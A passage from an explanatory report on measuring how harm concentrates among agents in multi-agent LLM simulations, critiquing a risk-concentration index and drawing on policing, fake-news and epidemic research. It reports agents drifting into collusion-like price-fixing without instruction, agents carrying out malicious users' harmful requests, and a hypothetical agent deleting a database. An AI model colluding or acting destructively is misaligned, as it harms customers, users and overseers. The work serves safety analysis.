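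Even there, "a small subset" overstates the concentration. The last column uses the Hall-Tideman formula, n × (1 − Gini coefficient), and gives about four or five effective agents out of ten in the economy. In the social network, the contributions are as concentrated as if 12 or 13 of the 20 agents had contributed equally and the rest nothing. Removing two or three agents would probably not fix such a network.

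The economy's agents could also contribute differently to risk because they have different jobs, incomes and wealth. When a rich agent consumes 60% of its resources instead of 80%, it takes more money out of the market than a poor agent making the same change, so its contribution can be large even if it behaves exactly like the others. Dividing each contribution by the agent's wealth would be a simple way to check this.

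Tang and colleagues illustrate the index with a single market run using Qwen-Plus, where it is 0.54. With ten agents, random division gives a value between 0.28 and 0.62 in 95% of single runs, so 0.54 isn't unusual. They also contrast a high-risk agent 1, whose instructions describe a short-term investment strategy, with a low-risk agent 20, which invests for the long term. But the market is supposed to have only ten agents, so either this run was larger than the others or the numbering is wrong. With 20 agents, the range for random division would be 0.35 to 0.60, which still includes 0.54.

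The difference in strategy is more interesting than the index value. Short-term traders plausibly make a market more volatile, and if the same short-term traders contributed the most in all five runs, that would be good evidence of lasting differences between agents. An index averaged over runs can't provide this evidence, because it doesn't depend on which agent contributes the most in each run.

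Another limitation is that all of the analysed runs ended in an extreme event. Showing that concentration is characteristic of extreme events would require computing the same index for calm runs. If calm runs had similar values, the concentration would be a general feature of the simulation.

### Synchronisation, instability and types of behaviour

Three other metrics in the framework concern agents or their behaviour. Agent risk synchronisation is the ratio of net to absolute contributions, which was introduced with the chance benchmarks, computed at each step and averaged over the run. It is high when agents push risk in the same direction. Tang and colleagues report that it was often above 0.3 and conclude that agents tend to raise or lower risk together.

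In the market it was between 0.25 and 0.35. With random signs, ten agents would average about 0.32, or 0.25 if all scores were the same size. The market values are therefore about what one would expect from traders who ignore one another. The random baseline may be higher, though, because traders who hold on a given day score zero and drop out of the calculation. If only five of the ten traded, random signs would give about 0.45.

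The second metric, the risk-instability correlation, compares the size of each agent's total contribution with the standard deviation of its scores over time. Because it was often above 0.6, Tang and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous agents behave erratically. But some correlation is likely even if they don't. Suppose one agent's scores alternate between 9 and 11, and another's between 0.9 and 1.1. They are equally erratic, since both vary by 10% around their average, but the first has ten times the total and standard deviation. A population of agents that differed only in scale would have a correlation of exactly 1. Rich and poor agents in the economy could differ in this way.

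A single huge action has a similar effect because it raises both the agent's total and its standard deviation. Dividing each standard deviation by the agent's average absolute score would remove the effect of scale, but not the effect of a single huge action.

Behaviour risk concentration is also a Gini coefficient, but computed over types of action. The economy has eight types, combining work or no work with four levels of consumption. The market has ten, one for each index traded, and the social network has six. The coefficient was often above 0.5, and Tang and colleagues conclude that a few types of behaviour produce most of the risk. These values are only a little higher than the average of 0.42 to 0.45 expected from dividing the risk at random among six to ten types.

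The way the types were defined could explain some of the excess. A type of action that agents choose often will accumulate a larger total than a rare one, even if each action is equally risky. In the economy, one of the eight types includes the baseline of working and consuming 80%. Actions of that type hardly differ from the baseline, so their scores will usually be small. In the market, an index with a large weight in the overall price will tend to have a large contribution whichever way agents trade it.

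### Deleting the highest-scoring actions

Tang and colleagues also tested whether their scores identify the actions that contribute most to the final risk. They replaced the three or ten highest-scoring actions in a run with the baseline action and measured how much the risk fell. The table gives the range of this reduction across the five models when ten actions were replaced, as a percentage of the original risk.

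| Simulation | Ten actions as a share of all | Chosen by Shapley value | Chosen by leave-one-out | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | 3.0% | 1 to 57% | −28 to 39% | −17 to 20% |
| TwinMarket | 3.7% | 51 to 78% | 22 to 64% | −5 to 8% |
| SocialNetwork | 2.4% | 9 to 40% | 9 to 39% | 3 to 15% |

The study's strongest result came from the market, where replacing fewer than 4% of the actions removed more than half of the risk with every model, while replacing ten random actions hardly changed the risk. The scores therefore contain information about cause and effect, at least within the replayed simulation.

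Tang and colleagues compared the Shapley value with rival methods in 30 settings, covering three simulations, five models and two numbers of deleted actions. The Shapley value gave the largest reduction in risk in 24 settings, and leave-one-out did in the other six. Five of those six involved deleting only three actions. With Llama 3.1 in the market, for example, leave-one-out cut the risk by 45%, compared with 17% for the Shapley value. Tang and colleagues label the leave-one-out method Agent Tracer, after a model trained to find the decisive error in a log, but they replaced that model with a leave-one-out calculation for each action. The other two rivals, in which a language model reads the log and scores each action, often did no better than random choice.

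With Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley values raised the risk by 32%. Replacing three random actions raised it by 86%, so the ranking was still better than choosing at random. The problem is probably the baseline, because the risk measure responds to changes in inflation, and an agent can change inflation by suddenly switching to "safe" behaviour for one step.

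The published numbers also probably contain a copying error. When three actions are deleted in the market, the results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, but they differ when ten are deleted. The three-action results for one of the models are therefore doubtful.

When a few actions cause most of a run's risk, that risk can be concentrated in a few agents by chance, even if no agent is more dangerous than the others. If all of a run's risk came from ten equally harmful actions, distributed at random among ten agents, the agents' Gini coefficient would average 0.48. With five such actions it would average 0.63, higher than any value reported for the economy. The deletion test suggests that a few actions matter a great deal, so chance could produce more concentration than either benchmark in the previous table allows for.

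### Later work on larger systems

No independent group seems to have repeated these simulations or applied the index to another system. The closest thing to a test is a 2026 follow-up, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, which examines whether conclusions about which agents drive an event in a small system still hold in a large one. Its corresponding author, Dongrui Liu, also worked on the January study.

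One study used data on 1,671,587 people who were active on the social platform Bluesky during two weeks in April 2026. It used the Aumann-Shapley value, which scales up everyone's activity together from zero and credits each person with their share of the resulting change. For a million people, this took about 9 milliseconds, compared with roughly 15 minutes to estimate Shapley values by sampling orders on the same computer.

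The main outcome was a measure of how much attention a topic attracted, calculated from each person's followers, posts on the topic and replies received. The researchers computed it for everyone, for samples of 100 drawn from the most visible 5% of users, and for random samples of 100. For a technology topic called Mythos, the attributed shares were:

| Users, by number of followers | Everyone | 100 visible users | 100 random users |
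|---|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 3.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| next 9% | 19.9% | 36.7% | 9.7% |
| other 90% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 89.5% |

Someone who studied only the visible users would attribute 48% of the attention to the top tenth of accounts, twice their share in the full data. The choice of participants causes most of this error, since random samples of the same size don't inflate the top tenth's share. A simulation made up mostly of influential characters could likewise overstate how much a few agents matter.

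The long tail's 76% is not a reliable measure of its influence, however. The calculation uses the logarithm of each person's follower count, so an account with a million followers counts only about three times as much on this feature as one with a hundred. A third of the attribution depends on this feature alone, and people receive a share of that third even if they never posted on the topic. The researchers explicitly do not claim that a large share implies counterfactual causation.

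They also prove that no single correction factor can generally convert shares from a small sample into shares for the full population, unless the outcome is a simple average over people. In one of their examples, the outcome is the variance of three agents' scores. The scores are 1, 1 and 2, and the agents' shares are −50%, −50% and 200%. If the sample leaves out the second agent, the first agent's share doubles to −100% while the third's stays at 200%. The January index would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, although neither of the remaining agents had changed. This example is relevant to the simulated social network, where the risk measure was also a variance.

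*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* also tests three simulations, with risk measures and baselines that differ from those of January. The researchers compared how much risk fell when they replaced the five agents with the largest contributions and when they replaced five random agents. If effects added up, these two numbers would give an estimate of the top five's share of the total. In the economy, for instance, replacing five random agents out of ten cut risk by 40%, while replacing the top five cut it by 76%. Under that assumption, replacing all ten would cut risk by 80%, and the top five would account for 76 of those 80 points.

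| Simulation | Agents | Fall, top five replaced | Fall, five random replaced | Implied share of top five | Share if divided at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| economy | 10 | 76% | 40% | 95% | 82% |
| social network | 20 | 32% | 21% | 38% | 58% |
| larger social network | 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% | about 4% | 3% |

These estimates are rough, because effects rarely add up exactly and the figures for the largest system are rounded. But they agree with the January results that the economy is more concentrated than random division, and the 20-agent social network is less concentrated. With 1,000 agents, replacing the five largest contributors has little effect in absolute terms, though several times the effect of replacing five at random.

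Outside simulations, the closest figures are still the activity scores in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*. Their Gini coefficient varied by only 0.005 across three snapshots taken over less than three days, but this is weak evidence of stability because the scores are cumulative and a couple of days add little to them.

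## What high and low concentration imply for prevention and blame

In the simulations described above, replacing the five largest contributors cut the risk by 76% in an economy of ten agents, but by only 1.5% in a social network of 1,000. These results suggest that operators should restrict the few agents that produce most of the harm when it is concentrated, and change the system the agents work in when it is spread out. This rule is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong in either case.

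### When restricting a few agents works

Restricting the largest contributors prevents most of a concentrated harm only under four conditions:

1. The operator can identify them before they do the harm.
2. They would have gone on contributing about as much as before.
3. No other agent takes over their part.
4. The total harm really falls without them.

A simple sum shows how quickly the benefit can shrink:

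> Harm prevented = future harm from the removed agents − harm from their replacements − extra harm from the agents that stay

In the five-agent example, A contributed 50 of a harm of 100. Suppose A was partly unlucky and would contribute 30 next month if it stayed. If A were removed, its replacement would contribute 15, and B would take on some of A's tasks and contribute 5 more. Removing A would then prevent a harm of 10, not 50.

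Removing one high-share agent can have no benefit when another agent would cause the same harm. Suppose two of ten agents, A and B, each send the same confidential file to an outsider. The harm is 100 once the outsider has the file, and a second copy adds nothing. A and B have Shapley values of 50 each and the other eight agents have 0, so the Gini coefficient is 0.8 and the top-2 share is 100%. But if the operator removes only A, the outsider still gets the file from B and the harm remains 100.

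The operator can check for redundancy by running the system without the agents in question. Tang and colleagues' deletion test removed single actions but replayed the other agents' recorded actions, so it couldn't show whether those agents would have taken over.

### Police officers with many complaints

Some police departments have used early warning systems since the 1970s to find officers who receive many complaints. In *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2020) estimated what removing such officers would achieve in Chicago.

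Chalfin and Kaplan first examined a five-year period in which 11,283 officers received 2,566 complaints about the use of force. The top 10% of officers accounted for 70% of these complaints. Chance alone would produce much of this concentration, because there were so few complaints per officer. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2% received 18.3% of them, compared with 26.2% in the real data. For the top 10%, the Poisson distribution gives about 55%, compared with the actual 70%.

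They then simulated replacing the officers with the most complaints. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by complaints during their 18 months of probation and followed them for another ten years. Replacing the top 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking would have prevented only 6% of the later use-of-force complaints. Replacing the top 2% (68 officers) would have prevented 2%.

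The 70% and the 6% come from different groups of officers, but other figures help explain the gap. Officers at the 90th percentile of the early ranking later received 2.76 complaints each, compared with 1.67 for the median officer. If 2.76 is typical of the top tenth, the 6% implies that these officers received about 15% of the later complaints and that their replacements would have received about 9%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting which officers will receive the most complaints. The rest comes from the complaints that replacements would receive, which offset more than half of the 15%.

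A longer trial period helps. With five years of records, replacing the top 5% of officers would have prevented slightly more than a tenth of the force complaints in the following six and a half years. But those officers would have had five years in which to do harm.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, and the data didn't show which duties each officer had. If some officers drew complaints because of where they worked, their replacements would have drawn them too, so even 6% may be too high. Similarly, if an operator replaces an AI agent but gives its successor the same role and instructions, the same problems could recur.

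The simulation also leaves out deterrence. Chalfin and Kaplan think that early warning systems could achieve far more by changing the behaviour of other officers than by removing a few. Removing an AI agent probably doesn't change how the other agents behave, because they don't normally learn of it.

Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, reached a similar conclusion using richer data on Chicago and a machine-learning model. The 1% of officers with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit on-duty misconduct in the next two years. But the top 5% accounted for only about 22% of this misconduct. Epidemiologists call this pattern, in which most cases come from the many people at low risk because so few are at high risk, the prevention paradox.

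Stoddard and colleagues still think targeting is worthwhile, because a simple count of past complaints predicts misconduct fairly well and costs little to compile. They assume a training course that reduces an officer's misconduct by 20%. Giving it to the riskiest 5% of officers would prevent about 4% of all misconduct, compared with 1% for a random 5%. Giving it to everyone would prevent 20%, but the department would have to train twenty times as many people.

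A small percentage can also be worth a lot of money. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, replacing the worst 1% of Chicago's officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million in legal payouts from 2009 to 2014.

### The people who shared most of the false news

Targeting would probably have worked much better against false news in the 2020 US election. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered voters on the platform from August to November. They counted links to political stories on sites that look like news outlets but lack the usual editorial checks. 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the voters, accounted for 80% of these links.

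Chance can't explain this result. These "supersharers" each posted about 2.8 such links a day, which implies almost 900,000 links from all the voters together. If those links had been distributed at random among the voters, the top 0.3% would have posted less than 2% of them.

The concentration was also predictable. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used only the August data to identify the 1,639 people who had shared 80% of the links that month. Suspending them then would have removed 66.8% of the fake news that the voters shared from September to November.

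The contrast with Chicago is probably mainly due to how often people did the thing being measured. An average supersharer posted over 80 links in August, while the average Chicago officer received about one force complaint every 22 years. If agents differ in how often they make a common small mistake, a few weeks of logs may be enough to find the worst ones, but logs help much less in predicting which agent will cause a rare disaster.

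Two of the four conditions remain doubtful even here. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues acknowledge that suspended users might have returned with other accounts. Other people might also have taken over the sharing, since supersharers supplied only about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

Twitter could also have reduced the harm without identifying anyone. A limit of 50 retweets a day would have affected 88% of supersharers but fewer than 1% of ordinary voters in the data. It would have removed 42% of the supersharers' fake news, but also 46% of their other news, and it would have affected almost half of the people who shared the most genuine political news.

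An operator could similarly limit how many messages any agent can send, or how many payments it can make, in a day. This is a change to the system, but it works best when harm is highly concentrated, whereas system changes usually work best when harm is spread out.

### Superspreading and targeted control

The spread of infectious diseases can be just as concentrated. An early analysis, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, suggested that about 10% of infectious people may have caused 80% of transmissions.

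*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) used models of such outbreaks to compare two kinds of control. Population-wide control makes everyone somewhat less infectious, while individual-specific control isolates some cases completely and leaves the rest alone. Individual-specific control worked better in the models.

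Suppose every infected person infects exactly two others. If a measure halves everyone's infectiousness, each case leads to exactly one more and the outbreak never ends. If each case instead has a one-half chance of being isolated, cases still lead to one more on average, but about half of them infect nobody, and every chain of infection eventually dies out. An operator trying to stop a false figure from spreading among agents might likewise do better to cut off some of them completely than to make all of them slightly more careful.

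Targeting the most infectious people improves the result further. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* simulates giving the top 20% of spreaders four times as much control effort as everyone else. Suppose this top fifth causes 80% of infections, and the authorities can isolate 20% of all cases. Isolating cases at random prevents 20% of infections. With targeting, the authorities isolate half of the top fifth and an eighth of the others, which is still 20% of cases, and prevent 42.5% of infections.

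The calculation assumes that someone knows who the top fifth are. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz note that superspreaders in the 2003 SARS outbreak shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them in advance.

### Measuring concentration that was predictable

Chalfin and Kaplan point out that harm can be concentrated without being predictable, for example if a different small group of officers accounts for most complaints each year.

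An operator can measure the predictable part of the concentration by choosing the top agents from one set of runs and computing their share of the harm in another set. Suppose ten identical agents divide each run's harm at random. The top three in any run account for 63% of its harm on average, but in the next run those three account for only 30% on average, which is their share of the agents. If the three chosen in advance still accounted for 55% of the harm in new runs, most of the concentration would come from lasting differences between agents, and restricting those three could reduce the harm.

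The two sets of runs must not overlap. In the Twitter study, 1,421 of the 1,639 people chosen from the August data (87%) were also among the 2,107 supersharers for the whole period. That percentage overstates how predictable supersharers were, because August counts towards both lists. The 66.8% figure doesn't have this problem.

Unlike police departments, operators of AI agents can test the same agents on thousands of tasks before deploying them. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will most likely not show it.

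### Three causes of low concentration

When harm is spread evenly, the index doesn't show what the operator should change. Suppose five agents contribute 20 each to a harm of 100. The agents may be doing small, separate amounts of harm, such as each wasting some computing time. They may all run on a model with the same flaw. Or the harm may come from their interaction, in which case each agent alone would do little or none. A few extra runs can help to distinguish these causes:

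| Cause | Each agent run alone | Same roles on another model | Same agents under other rules | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small separate contributions | harm of about 20 each | little change | little change | a limit or charge for every agent |
| flaw in the shared model | harm of about 20 each | harm falls | little change | retrain or replace the model |
| interaction | little or no harm | may change | harm changes | change the rules, the layout or the number of agents |

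A real system can have more than one of these causes. The test with another model can also miss a shared flaw, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Interacting agents can produce a collective result that none of them favours. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that all behaved like copies of one model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Each agent gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds.

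Most groups eventually settled on one word, but it was sometimes the word that the agents had initially disfavoured. For example, individual agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents based on GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups developed one that became stronger with size:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
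|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The agents in each group were interchangeable, so none contributed more than the others on average, and replacing one with another copy would change nothing. Risk could still look concentrated in a single run of a small group, because early choices had a large influence and an attribution might single out whichever agents happened to play first.

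The game is much simpler than real work, and preferring a word isn't in itself harmful. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a test with ten agents will predict how a thousand will behave.

### Equal shares and unequal remedies

An equal division can also hide how easily an operator could stop the harm. In *RISKLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated three identical sellers of a product that cost 10 to make. The sellers could message each other publicly, and in one pattern the price stayed at 15, although perfect competition would have brought it down to 10.

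With 99 customers per round, the overcharge was 495. If all customers buy from the cheapest seller, any one seller could have ended the overcharge by charging 10. The overcharge therefore required all three sellers to charge a high price, so each has a Shapley value of 165 and the Gini coefficient is 0. The usual rule for risk spread this evenly would be to change the system, but changing one seller's behaviour would be enough. Removing a seller might achieve nothing, because the other two could go on charging 15.

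Blocking the messages might also have worked, but the price pattern alone doesn't show that the sellers needed them. RISKLAB, software designed for such comparisons, lets a researcher change the layout, the rules of interaction or the agents' instructions while keeping everything else the same.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a related study by an overlapping team (Huang, Jiang and colleagues), found that groups of agents frequently behaved in ways resembling collusion and conformity without being instructed to. It concludes that existing safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these problems on their own.

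Changing the layout is not a dependable remedy either. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents in different layouts carried out harmful requests from a malicious user. A layout with a central coordinator was the riskiest of the three they compared for web browser tasks, but the safest for writing code. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the layout, and the newer models mostly resisted harmful requests under every layout.

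These results cover deliberate misuse and may not apply to accidents. They still suggest that an operator should test a new layout on the actual system before relying on it, and consider using a better model instead of changing the layout.

### A large contribution is not yet responsibility

An operator can restrict an agent without deciding whether it is to blame, just as a doctor can isolate an infectious patient who has done nothing wrong. Blame depends on what the agent knew, whether it could have acted differently, and who gave it its instructions, as well as on its contribution to the harm.

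The agent that contributes most to the risk may not be the one most at fault. A delegate that deletes a database may have been following an orchestrator's instruction, with no sign that the data still mattered. If it had no way to check or refuse, the fault lies more with whoever gave the instruction or designed the system. Whether an AI agent can deserve blame at all is disputed, but the same considerations apply to the people who build, instruct and supervise it.

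Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put numbers on some of this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their *degree of responsibility* starts from a simple question: how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent alone? If the smallest such number is k, then

> Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In one of their examples, a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5. Each of the six supporters alone could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

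Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, and they distinguish two cases that the Shapley value treats alike. If all three agents were needed to cause a harm, each has a degree of 1, but if any one of them would have been enough, each has a degree of 1/3.

Their *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to have, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

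The earlier invoice example shows how far these measures can diverge. A and B each supplied a false invoice, either of which would have been enough, and C paid out 100. Suppose that A and B each believed that nobody else was supplying an invoice, and both were sure that C would pay. A knew its invoice was false, B thought there was a 5% chance that its own was false, and C thought there was a 10% chance that it was paying a false one.

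| Agent | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 16.7 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| C | 66.7 | 1 | 0.10 |

C made the largest contribution to the harm but has only a tenth of A's degree of blame. An index calculated from the Shapley values would correctly show that the harm was concentrated, but anyone who used it to assign blame would wrongly start with C.

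The degree of blame depends heavily on the beliefs an investigator assigns to each agent. An AI agent's written reasoning may give some evidence of those beliefs, but it can be incomplete or misleading. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what an agent should have believed instead of what it did believe. If C had skipped a check that would have exposed the false invoices, its degree of blame calculated this way could rise to 1.

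### Shared responsibility

Low concentration creates a different difficulty for blame. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The same problem arises when a hundred agents each contribute 1% of a harm, and each agent's owner could argue that 1% is too little to matter.

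Chockler and Halpern's measure is only a partial answer to this argument. If all hundred agents were necessary, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 despite its small share, but if any one of them would have been enough, each has a degree of only 1/100. In the invoice example, it seems odd that A's degree of blame would fall from 1 to 1/2 if it had known that B was also supplying a false invoice.

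Some philosophers avoid this result by denying that responsibility is a fixed quantity divided among people. Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person can be fully responsible for an outcome even when others are too. On this view, each owner's responsibility depends on that owner's own conduct, so it could be that all hundred owners are fully responsible or that none are, however concentrated the harm is.

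Compensation is different because the payments should add up to the loss. Under joint and several liability, the parties can use contributions to help divide the cost among themselves, although a court might also want to consider who knew about the danger.

An index over agents also leaves out people who are not agents in the system. In the simulated market, each seller accounts for a third of the overcharge. In a real market, whoever told the sellers to maximise profit and let them exchange messages would have no share, but might be the most to blame.
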